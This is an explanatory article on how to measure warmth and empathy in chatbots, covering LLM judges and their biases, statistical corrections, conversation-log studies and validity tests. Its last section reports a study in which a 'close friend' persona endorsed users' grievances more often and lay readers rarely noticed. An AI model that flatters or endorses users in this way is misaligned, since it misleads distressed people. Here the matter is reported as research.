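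She and colleagues then read the dialogues on which the judge and the people differed most. GPT-o3-pro was polite and constructive. In one case, it pointed out the patient's mistake and said it wasn't too late to correct it. People seemed to want the supporter to recognise the patient's distress first, and some of the suggestions could have put more pressure on the patient. When the team asked Gemini to explain its scores, its answers emphasised formality, accurate information and suitable advice. Such explanations can suggest hypotheses, but they are also generated text and may not describe what produced the scores.

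The team suspects that Gemini 2.5 Flash was too weak to judge GPT-o3-pro, and advises using a judge that outperforms the models it rates. That would be hard for a deployer who already uses the strongest model. It may also be unnecessary, since recognising a fault is often easier than writing a faultless reply. The rubric is another likely cause. It defines general empathy as how warmly and supportively the reply acknowledges and validates the patient's feelings, and doesn't mention unwanted advice. Huang and colleagues asked their judge a separate question about advice, and leading models got their lowest scores on it. The two studies differ in language, models and judge, so the comparison only suggests that such a question would have helped. A deployer could test this by adding one and rescoring the same dialogues.

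### Rubric wording

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of wording by rewriting a rubric to rely on things a judge can count. For instance, "holds back from giving advice" could become "contains no more than one suggestion". The rewrite cut the spread between strong judges by 85%, which then gave exactly the same score in 19 out of 20 cases. The new wording hardly changed the scores of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. They conclude that clearer wording can remove some disagreement, while the rest comes from judges that are too weak for the task.

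The 85% is a gain in reliability, but it may come with a loss of validity. Five judges that count suggestions will agree, but a count scores every suggestion the same, and one gentle suggestion at the right moment may be better than none. Before adopting a countable rubric, a deployer should check that its scores follow people's ratings as closely as the old ones did.

### Position, length and the judge's own family

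A judge comparing two replies may favour one because of its position. Judging each pair twice, with the order swapped, reveals this bias. Suppose the judge prefers a chatbot's new version to the old one in 80% of runs when the new version's reply comes first and in 60% when it comes second. The order shifts the result by 20 points. The average, 70%, is a fairer estimate of how often the new version wins than the 80% a developer would report by always putting it first.

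Length bias is harder to separate from quality, for both model judges and people. In data that Findeis and colleagues analysed, GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer replies only slightly more than human experts did, so human ratings wouldn't have solved the problem. They set no length limit on the dialogues and name this as a weakness of their study. The padding test for human raters also works for model judges, and it is cheap enough for a deployer to run on a thousand replies.

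A judge may also favour models from its own family. She and colleagues reduced this risk by ruling out as a judge every model that had written dialogues. Another approach is to use two judges, but they can't settle the matter by themselves. Suppose judge X scores its own family's assistant 0.8 points above a rival, and the rival's judge Y scores the same assistant 0.2 points below the rival. If the true difference is d and each judge adds a bonus for its own family, then

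d + bonus of X = 0.8

d − bonus of Y = −0.2

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the two bonuses add up to 1.0 points, but not how large each one is. X's assistant is 0.8 points better if X is unbiased, but 0.2 points worse if Y is unbiased. Finding the true difference requires an outside standard, such as human ratings of the same replies.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

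A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate. Suppose it labels replies as cold or not cold, and people have labelled some of the same replies. Sensitivity is the share of truly cold replies that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of the other replies that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate of cold replies is p, the judge flags

flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

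and solving for p gives

p = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 and flags 15% of replies, the implied true rate is (0.15 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.7, or about 7%.

| | Flagged as cold | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 57 | 14 | 71 |
| Not cold | 93 | 836 | 929 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

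The raw figure is twice the true one because the judge rates so many good replies and flags some of them by mistake. About 62% of its flags (93 out of 150) are wrong. The correction fixes the overall rate but doesn't show which flags are wrong, so a single flag isn't enough to justify rewriting a reply or disciplining staff.

The corrected rate is also sensitive to error in the specificity estimate. If the 0.9 comes from 200 replies that people labelled as not cold, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.94. The corrected rate is 1.5% at the low end of that interval and 12% at the high end, so reporting only "7%" would hide most of the uncertainty. With 2,000 such replies, the range of corrected rates narrows to about 5% to 9%.

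For scores, the usual correction adds the average difference between people and the judge:

corrected average = judge's average on all replies + (people's average − judge's average on the labelled replies)

The labelled replies need to be a random sample. For GPT-o3-pro's general empathy, adding the average difference between the human and judge scores to the judge's average gives 5 + (4.03 − 5) = 4.03. This is just the human average, because a judge that always gives the same score adds no information.

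If the judge follows people's ratings closely enough, its scores make estimates from a small labelled sample more precise. When both sets of scores have the same spread and their correlation is r, the variance of the differences between them is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the human scores. For the DeepSeek model's general empathy, r was 0.72 and the factor is 0.56, so 100 labelled replies plus many judged ones give about as precise an average as 180 labelled replies alone. For Swallow, r was 0.46 and the factor is 1.08, so the simple correction would be slightly less precise than averaging the human ratings alone.

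A judge's scores need a separate correction for each assistant. Gemini's ratings of general empathy were 0.97 points too high for GPT-o3-pro and 0.86 too low for Swallow. Applying Swallow's correction to GPT-o3-pro would raise its score to 5.86, above the scale's maximum of 5. A correction may also fail after a developer updates an assistant, because the judge's error rates may be different for the new style of reply. The safest course is to collect a new sample of human labels after each major update.

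### ImpactBench

ImpactBench is a public benchmark that tests whether a model's behaviour is likely to help or harm its users. It applies the checklist format on a large scale and compares the judge with experts. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) dates the launch to October 2026 and calls the benchmark's summary of each model an "AI Nutrition Label". The project brings together the MIT Media Lab, the Psychology of Technology Institute and groups at the University of Southern California and Berkeley.

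*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric pairs an observable behaviour with a label for whether it is desirable. For example, guiding a student towards their own solution counts as beneficial. The team ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, and an LLM judge decided whether each behaviour occurred.

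Models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst model was 15.9 points for showing desirable behaviours and 38.6 points for avoiding undesirable ones, so the second measure is more useful to a deployer choosing a model. Emotional support was a common strength, and support for users' own learning was the weakest area. The strength in emotional support is consistent with the low scores for advice restraint in Huang and colleagues' study, because a model can comfort someone warmly and still give unwanted advice. A model's score for emotional support depends on which behaviours the benchmark counts as part of it.

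The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the 83.3% isn't high merely because one label was very common. The judge and the experts still disagreed on one case in six. If those errors were equally likely in both directions and equally common on every metric, the correction formula would raise the 68.7% to about 78% and the 53.1% to about 55%. Such errors pull every rate towards 50%, which makes models look more alike than they are. Real errors probably vary by metric, as they did in Kumar and colleagues' study, and a single kappa for 809 metrics can hide some on which the judge is little better than chance.

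Results for a single metric are also rough because each model has exactly six conversations per metric. If a model behaves well in five of the six, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of good behavior runs from about 44% to 97%. Totals across hundreds of metrics are much steadier, but they depend on how the metrics are weighted. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the ranking changed with the weights, the benchmark and the user's age group.

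### When judges agree with each other

Huang and colleagues doubt that human ratings can serve as a standard for emotional support. They note that people agree poorly about such conversations, their disagreements vary with identity and culture, and longer replies sway them. They therefore look for evidence that needs no human ratings, mainly agreement among model judges. Five judges from different model families had correlations between 0.47 and 0.63 individually and about 0.84 as a group. The team compares this with a ceiling of about 0.45 for human raters.

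The comparison with people is unfair if 0.45 is the correlation between two individual raters, because averaging reduces random error whoever does the rating. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five people whose ratings correlate at 0.45 has a reliability of 0.80, close to the judges' 0.84. The cultural differences are a stronger argument against a universal human standard, but a shop doesn't need one because it can ask its own customers.

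Agreement could also come from a shared taste, since companies train their models on similar text and reward similar manners. Suppose each judge's scores vary with the real quality of the reply, a taste that all judges share (for polished wording, say) and the judge's own random error. The table compares two cases in which quality and taste are unrelated.

| | Judges follow quality | Judges follow a shared taste |
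|---|---|---|
| Variation due to quality | 60% | 10% |
| Variation due to shared taste | 0% | 50% |
| Variation due to random error | 40% | 40% |
| Correlation between two judges | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation between one judge and quality | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Correlation between the average of five judges and quality | 0.94 | 0.38 |

The judges agree equally well in both cases, so their agreement can't show which case applies. Adding judges helps a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

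Huang and colleagues reply that if judges agreed because of shared training, models from the same period should agree most. They used judges released up to 17 months apart and found correlations from 0.37 to 0.62, which depended on the judges' capability, not on how close their release dates were. This is good evidence that the agreement doesn't come from a preference specific to one generation of models, but it doesn't rule out a preference that every company trains for and that stronger models learn more thoroughly.

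A better test in the same study uses models built to behave in known ways, so the correct ranking is known in advance. Scores from the rubric matched 13 of 16 predictions about these models. Shared taste alone is unlikely to explain this result, although deliberately built-in behaviour is probably easier to detect than the differences between two ordinary assistants.

Huang and colleagues also compared the judges with human ratings of real emotional-support conversations. The correlation was about 0.40, and a measure that handles tied ratings better gave only 0.15. But the supporters were rating themselves, and in the Lend an Ear experiment, people's ratings of their own empathy were unrelated to the empathy they expressed. The low figures may therefore be due as much to unreliable self-ratings as to poor judges. The team accepts that its checks are "not a replacement for a same-rubric human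 pilot", meaning a trial in which people apply the judges' own rubric.

A shop could run a pilot that compares model judges with customers on a few hundred replies, including pairs in which the more polished reply is the less caring one. One reply might be "We appreciate your patience and value your feedback regarding this delivery", and the other "oh no, the birthday!! so sorry, sending the money now". If five judges prefer the first for empathy and most customers prefer the second, the judges' agreement reflects a taste that most customers don't share.

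## Measuring behaviour in real conversation logs

Logs, the stored conversations between a chatbot and its users, record what people ask for outside tests and how often they ask for it. Tests can miss some of these requests because a simulated customer asks only for what its designer thought of, and a judge can score only the conversations it receives. From its logs, the shop might learn that one customer in ten asks the refund assistant about something other than refunds, or that the assistant becomes curt whenever a customer writes in Polish.

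Developers give up control when they measure behaviour in real conversations. Customers aren't usually assigned to versions of an assistant at random, so the logs of two versions can differ just because different people used them. Logs also aren't available until after release, and they don't record what customers thought but didn't type.

### From stored chats to percentages

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is a large early example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team looked for values in Claude's replies, meaning considerations about what is good or important that seemed to shape a reply. Examples include warmth, honesty and brevity. The table shows the usual steps of a log analysis and how the team carried them out.

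| Step | In *Values in the Wild* |
|---|---|
| Sampling | The team drew 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 |
| Removing personal details | The labelling models left private information out of their answers, and the team dropped labels that only a few conversations shared |
| Filtering | Claude 3.5 Haiku picked out the 308,210 conversations (44%) that called for subjective judgement |
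| Labelling | Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the values in Claude's replies, using one to four words for each |
| Aggregating | Software grouped the resulting 3,307 values into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5 |
| Checking against people | Six people reviewed labels on 80 to 90 conversations |

The percentages apply only to the conversations that the team kept after filtering. "Professionalism" appeared in 22.9% of these, but the figure for all 700,000 could be quite different.

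The wording of a labelling question also affects the result. With a prompt for values that users had stated explicitly, the model found some in 45% of conversations. With a prompt about how Claude responded to values that users had expressed or strongly implied, the answers indicated user values in 64% of conversations.

The reviewers accepted the labels for Claude's values in 79 of the 80 conversations (98.8%). They checked whether the model's list covered the values they had in mind, and whether its reasoning over- or under-interpreted the conversation. Approving a list is easier than producing the same one, so comparing two independent sets of labels would have been a stricter test. The reviewers also saw only conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and the team did not measure how well the reviewers agreed with each other.

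They reported that when a user asks for a prayer, "religious devotion" shapes the text, but it's debatable whether to count it as Claude's value. The same problem applies to tone, since a condolence card that Claude writes for a user is warm regardless of how Claude treats that user. A developer measuring tone should therefore label what the assistant says to the user separately from what it writes for the user to send.

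### Four axes from 339 values

Thousands of separate percentages are hard to compare, so Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, reduces them to four scales, or axes. The team first grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones. It then sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, split equally among three models and 20 languages, or about 5,000 for each combination of model and language. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled them. It marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation.

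People ask for different things, so the team controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. One common way to do this is to subtract the score expected from those facts from the observed score. Suppose 90% of replies about bereavement are warm, but only 10% of replies about spreadsheets are. A warm reply then counts as 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if it is about bereavement and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it is about a spreadsheet.

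The next step, dimensionality reduction, looks for values that tend to appear together. Warm replies are often also encouraging and positive, and less often rigorous and accurate, so these two groups end up at opposite ends of one axis. In the usual form of the method, a conversation's position on an axis is

position = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₃₉x₃₃₉

where x₁ is the adjusted label for the first value and w₁ is that value's weight, which is positive for one end of the axis and negative for the other. On each of Anthropic's axes, a small set of values does most of the work.

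| Axis | Typical values at the first end | Typical values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth–rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candour–execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimisation |

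Each model's score is the average position of its conversations, measured in standard deviations from the overall average. Anthropic's summary of the models gives these scores for the first three axes.

| Model | Deference–caution | Warmth–rigour | Depth–brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 towards deference | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.14 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 towards deference | 0.10 towards rigour | 0.08 towards brevity |
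| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards caution | Not given | 0.23 towards depth |

The missing figure for Opus 4.7 should be about 0.07 towards rigour, because three equal samples have to average zero. That conflicts with Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.7 leans furthest towards rigour, since Opus 4.6 is at 0.10. Both figures are small, so it would be unwise to rank the two models on this axis.

Sonnet 4.6 is clearly the warmest of the three models on average, but the average predicts little about any one chat. Sonnet is 0.27 standard deviations warmer than Opus 4.6, so if warmth scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Sonnet conversation would be warmer than a randomly chosen Opus conversation about 58% of the time.

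Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed users' ideas, joked and offered comfort, while Opus 4.7 more often challenged assumptions and warned of risks unprompted. It says these profiles match the impressions of users and its own staff, and takes this as a sign that the method tracks something real. The Decoder objects that the profiles also largely match Anthropic's own descriptions of its models, so the agreement is not an independent check. Ratings from people who didn't know which model had written each reply would be stronger evidence.

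### What the axes leave out

Together, the four axes account for about 15% of the variation in the labels. According to The Decoder, this is 15% of the variation left after the controls, so their share of the total variation is smaller.

Still, 15% is far more than chance would produce. If all 339 values varied equally and independently, four axes would capture about 1.2% of the variation (4/339). Some of the other 85% is probably labelling error, which no axis could capture. The rest is real behaviour that the axes miss, so a new model could become more sarcastic without moving noticeably on any of them. A developer who uses the axes to monitor updates should also track individual values.

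Knowing which model wrote a reply explains only about 1.5% of the variation along the warmth–rigour axis. This figure is the average of the three squared positions on that axis, (0.17² + 0.10² + 0.07²) / 3, or about 0.015. The 15% does not measure how much the models differ either.

### Are warmth and rigour opposites?

An axis combines two qualities into one number, so they can cancel out. For example, the table adds one point for warmth and subtracts one for rigour.

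| Reply | Warmth | Rigour | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh no, the birthday! So sorry, your money's on its way!" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "We sent the refund today. Banks take up to two working days." | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "I'm so sorry it missed the birthday. We sent the refund today, and banks take up to two working days." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Noted." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best reply and the worst one get the same position, which is another reason to score each quality separately.

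Anthropic says Claude can express warmth and rigour in the same conversation, but reports that more of one usually went with less of the other. The Decoder adds that deference and caution showed the same pattern, whereas depth and brevity could appear together, as could candour and execution. So two of the four axes pair qualities that aren't really opposites.

Even the trade-off between warmth and rigour could partly result from the method. Long replies tend to show more of every value. If an analysis removes that tendency first, it measures whether a reply is warmer than its total would suggest, so a higher score for one value has to mean lower scores for others. Counting the original labels would help test this. Suppose 500 of 1,000 replies are warm and 400 are rigorous. If the two qualities were unrelated, about 200 replies would have both. A count of 120 would be evidence of a real trade-off,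 though only in how the model usually writes. A single reply can still have both qualities, as the third reply in the table does in two sentences.

### Warmth in 20 languages

Among the 20 languages, Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. In Hindi and Arabic, it used more humour and polite language, and praised people's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic points out that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask for feedback on the same business plan could therefore form different opinions of the plan's quality.

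Anthropic doesn't know the cause. Claude's training may work less consistently in languages with less data, or the data in some languages may contain more professional writing. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms, in which case some of the variation is desirable.

The labelling model could be partly responsible too. Hindi marks respect in its pronouns and verb forms, so a labeller that treats politeness as warmth would rate Hindi replies as warmer even if they offered no more comfort. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out such a bias. Translation is an imperfect test because a reply translated from English may lack the phrases that bias the labeller in original Hindi. Native speakers' ratings of replies first written in their own language would be better evidence, and the raters could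 also say whether they welcomed the extra warmth.

### Emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations

Counting labels alone can't explain why one group of chats is warmer than another. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) therefore combined logs with a survey and a controlled trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran about 36 million automatic classifications on more than three million conversations to look for affective cues (signs of emotion or attachment from either side).

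Each of their 25 classifiers is a question that a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Five cover broad themes in the whole conversation, such as loneliness or vulnerability. The other 20 look for specific behaviour, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling the user "honey". To save computing, a specific classifier runs only if a related broad one has returned "yes". Anyone using them to measure tone would therefore miss an assistant that said "honey" in an otherwise routine refund chat.

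When classifiers check each message separately, long conversations produce more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Phang and colleagues adjusted for this in an additional analysis, and for the main log study they had the model read each conversation as a whole.

The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples. They also compared classifier results with survey answers for about 400 users who chatted mostly in English. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend also triggered more of the classifiers, which is some evidence of convergent validity. But the survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, while the voice mode under study was at first available only on phones.

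Averages from conversation logs can mislead. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. A change that affected only those few would barely move the average.

In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. The trial tested whether voice makes conversations more emotional by randomly assigning people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice for 28 days. Among the 981 people who completed it, the team found no clear evidence that voice led to more affective cues. The assistant's messages triggered the classifiers more often in text than in either voice mode. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

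The trial has weaknesses: participants couldn't choose the voice, many had assigned topics, and those who stayed, out of the 2,539 who signed up, may be unusual. But it was a useful test of the classifiers. The engaging voice triggered the classifiers for assistant messages more often than the neutral voice did, as it should have, while users' messages showed no such pattern.

### When the mix of chats changes

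The same problem arises when a developer follows one assistant over time. Suppose a judge rates the assistant warm in 80% of advice chats and 20% of coding chats, and advice falls from half of all use to a fifth.

| Kind of chat | Rated warm | Share of use before | Share of use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Coding | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| **All chats rated warm** | | **50%** | **32%** |

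Before the change, average warmth is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50%. Afterwards it is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32%. The average drops by 18 points even though the model treats every user as before. A developer who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the model had become less warm and spend weeks trying to fix it.

Matching compares advice chats with advice chats and coding chats with coding chats, so that a change in the mix of requests isn't mistaken for a change in the chatbot. It works less well when the requests within a category change. If advice chats used to be about break-ups and are now mostly about tax, warmth within the category will fall even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Finer categories help but leave fewer chats in each, and new kinds of request have no earlier chats to compare with.

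If the developer wants a single figure, they can weight both periods to the same mix of chats. The choice of mix can change the result. If an update makes advice chats less warm and coding chats warmer, for example, average warmth may rise or fall depending on how much weight each type gets.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Advice chats rated warm | 80% | 70% |
| Coding chats rated warm | 20% | 30% |
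| Average if half of chats are advice | 50% | 50% |
| Average if a fifth of chats are advice | 32% | 38% |

The update made no difference with the old mix and added six points with the new one. Each result is correct for its own mix, so the developer should publish the rates for each category along with the average. Weighting also magnifies noise in rare categories. If the new period contained only 20 advice chats and they made up half of the weighted average, sampling error in those chats alone would give the average a margin of error of about nine points either way.

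Anthropic's 2026 study gives 20 languages equal shares, which makes them easier to compare but means the overall averages don't describe a typical user's experience. People also often choose their model, so those who pick Opus may differ from those who pick Sonnet in ways that controls for task and topic don't account for.

Controls can also hide part of the assistant's effect, as when a cold assistant makes users less friendly and the analysis adjusts for their friendliness. Huang, Durmus and colleagues note that their labels don't record whether the user or Claude expressed a value first. One remedy is to control only for the user's opening message, which the assistant can't have influenced.

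Replaying the same set of past messages to both versions removes differences in the mix of prompts. Anthropic has similarly used identical prompts, though with constructed scenarios, to compare how twelve models handle conflicts between pairs of the 3,307 values. Replay works well for a first reply. After that, the logged user's next message responds to something the new version never wrote, and a simulated user would bring back the problems of staged tests. The set also goes out of date as people find new uses for the assistant, and replaying private messages may require users' permission.

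### Privacy and outside checks

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, so companies restrict who can read the logs. The tool Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation. Researchers see only totals and descriptions of groups, and the tool drops any group that is too small. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* describes a study that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

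Even when a report leaves out the figures for small groups, readers can sometimes work them out from the figures it does publish. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic counts such an inference as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about a person, a small group or an organisation. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from its published data, and they identified nobody.

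The same protections make measurement harder. In the 2025 study, the tool could relate only two features of a conversation at a time, such as Claude's values and the task. Comparing models on matched tasks requires at least three features (the trait, the task and the model). For one three-way analysis, the team had to draw a second sample of 1.5 million conversations.

Mistakes are also harder to find when nobody can read the chats. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection where they could check the answers against the text. But WildChat's conversations are more casual than Claude's usual ones, and some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude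 data. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected the question was badly worded.

Oxford's early results suggest that users are more positive in conversations where Claude is warm, though Claude's warmth could be affecting users' mood or the reverse. Anthropic warns that the published accuracy figures for its tool cover only the topics of conversations, not judgements of Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. It also warns that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, the tool will give one even when the question doesn't apply. Asking "In what way was the assistant cold?" would produce reports of coldness in kind replies, so the question needs a "not cold" option.

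Anthropic's contracts left the three partner groups free to publish unflattering findings. But the company chose the partners, ran the software and decided which results to share. It also edited or removed clusters covering about 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study. Outsiders can check the published totals for consistency, as with the rigour scores above, but they can't check the labels against the conversations.

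In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations that users agreed to share. These cover 52 models, with an average of about 470 conversations each, far too few to compare warmth by model, language and task. People who share their chats may also leave out the most personal ones, where warmth matters most. A shop is better placed because it can ask a random sample of its customers to let staff read their chats and check the labels.

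## Whether users, observers and the model's own answers agree

A shop that wants to know how warm its assistant is can ask customers, have observers read the transcripts, or give the assistant a questionnaire. If all three methods measure warmth, an assistant that scores high on one should score high on the others. But agreement alone doesn't prove that they measure warmth. A quick refund might impress both customers and observers, who might then give the assistant high marks for everything. To rule this out, the shop has to measure at least one other trait.

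### The multitrait–multimethod test

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when the same people rated those traits on the same form.

Suppose customers and trained observers both rate the warmth and clarity of the same 300 conversations. The table shows invented correlations between these ratings, with each measure's reliability in italics and the correlations between customers' and observers' ratings of the same trait in bold.

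| | Warmth, customers | Clarity, customers | Warmth, observers | Clarity, observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, customers | *0.85* | | | |
| Clarity, customers | 0.60 | *0.80* | | |
| Warmth, observers | **0.45** | 0.20 | *0.75* | |
| Clarity, observers | 0.15 | **0.40** | 0.35 | *0.70* |

The observers' ratings pass the test because the two bold figures are higher than the observers' own correlation between warmth and clarity (0.35), and much higher than the correlations between one group's warmth scores and the other's clarity scores (0.20 and 0.15). The customers' ratings fail because their warmth and clarity scores correlate at 0.60, so a customer's warmth score predicts the same customer's clarity score better than it predicts the observers' warmth score.

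The likely cause is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of a soldier's physique, intelligence and character agreed too closely to be believable. In the refund service, the overall impression might come from relief at getting the money back.

Warm replies may actually be clearer, so the shop needs an experiment to distinguish that explanation from a halo effect. It can send half of its customers Reply A and the other half Reply A with "I'm sorry it missed the birthday" in front, then ask both groups how clear the refund date was. Since the sentence about the date is the same in both versions, the difference is a halo effect if the second group rates it as clearer.

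### How noise hides agreement

Random error has the opposite effect and makes measures seem to agree less than they do. Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose customers' and observers' views of warmth truly correlate at 0.7, but the customer survey has a reliability of 0.6 and the observers' ratings have a reliability of 0.5. The shop will measure a correlation of about 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.38, and may conclude that the two groups mostly disagree. Even if their views correlated perfectly, the measured correlation would be only about 0.55.

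Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling recovers the true correlation (0.38 / 0.55 = 0.7). But the correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. If the observers' reliability were really 0.3, the same 0.38 would imply a true correlation of 0.9. The correction also can't remove a halo effect. In the table above, it raises the correlation between the two warmth measures from 0.45 to 0.56, but it also raises the customers' correlation between warmth and clarity from 0.60 to 0.73, so the customers' ratings still fail.

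### An empathic coach that users didn't notice

The exercise-coaching experiment by Li and colleagues compared users' ratings with an LLM judge's scores and with what the users went on to do. It tested three chatbots that ran on GPT-4o and followed the same plan for each session. One had a prompt instructing it not to be empathetic. The standard version had no such instruction. The third also had a module that looked for openings for empathy, such as "I could have done better", and chose a response modelled on how health professionals answer patients.

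Participants chatted on WhatsApp every two days and switched versions every week, so they used each version twice over six weeks. After each chat they reported their recent step counts and rated the advice, and once a week they rated the chatbot. Of the 33 people who started, 13 provided enough data to analyse.

The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 237 conversations on EPITOME's three kinds of empathic act to check that the versions differed. These included conversations with people who later dropped out. The unempathic version scored significantly lower on all three, but the standard and empathic versions did not differ significantly.

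| | Unempathic | Standard | Empathic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations the judge scored | 76 | 80 | 81 |
| Users' weekly rating of "empathetic" | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Users' rating of the advice as useful (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Average daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Average change in steps during a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |

Users' average empathy ratings are in the expected order, but the differences are well within the margin of error, and some users rated the unempathic version as the most empathic.

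The behavioural benefit of empathy was small and uncertain. Steps rose by 99 during an average week with the empathic version and fell by 96 with the unempathic one. The 195-step gap is about 4% of the daily total, and the uncertainty around each figure is more than 800 steps. No difference in steps between versions was statistically significant. Over the whole study, steps rose by about 69 per day, whichever version people were using. Participants said the regular check-ins held them accountable, which may explain this rise better than empathy does.

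The stronger evidence for a benefit comes from two survey questions. People's intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could do so each improved by 0.011 points more per day with the empathic version than with the unempathic one, which adds up to nearly half a point on a five-point scale over six weeks. Both results were only just statistically significant, and the study tested many outcomes.

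The paper also reports that intention fell by 0.09 points a day overall. This is probably a misprint, because intention would then have dropped almost four points in six weeks, yet the averages stayed above 4. If the true figure is 0.009, intention held steady with the empathic version and fell slightly with the unempathic one.

Warmth may influence people who don't consciously notice it, as Li and colleagues suggest, but these data can't distinguish such an effect from chance. In the interviews, several participants said they hadn't thought of the coach as something that should be empathic, and one "did not really care". When people rate a quality they paid no attention to, their ratings will be mostly noise, even if the quality affected them.

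### Lay readers and experts

Readers in the coaching study failed to notice a lack of empathy, but it can matter more when they fail to notice that a reply agrees with something it should question. Suppose someone writes that a friend who cancelled dinner obviously doesn't respect them. A chatbot can soothe ("That sounds hurtful"), reframe ("Could something have come up?") or endorse ("You're right, she doesn't respect you"). *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured these three behaviours in nearly 9,000 replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to 2,991 Reddit posts. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

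Two LLM judges scored all the replies. Both personas soothed more than the model did by default. Compared with that default, the friend persona endorsed more (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed slightly less, while the therapist persona endorsed less (by 0.10 standard deviations) and reframed more.

For comparison, two clinically trained raters scored 60 of the replies, and 94 American adults without such training scored 90 of them, with about three people per reply. The table gives weighted kappas, except in the last row, which gives intraclass correlations.

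| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Experts' average and Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Experts' average and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Experts' average and lay average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One lay reader and another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Of the 30 endorsements that both experts marked, a majority of lay readers spotted 18 (60%), compared with 86% for soothing. Lay readers rated the personas about equally helpful: 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default. A developer who chose a persona by these ratings would have no reason to prefer one over another, and might not learn that the friend more often tells upset people they are right.

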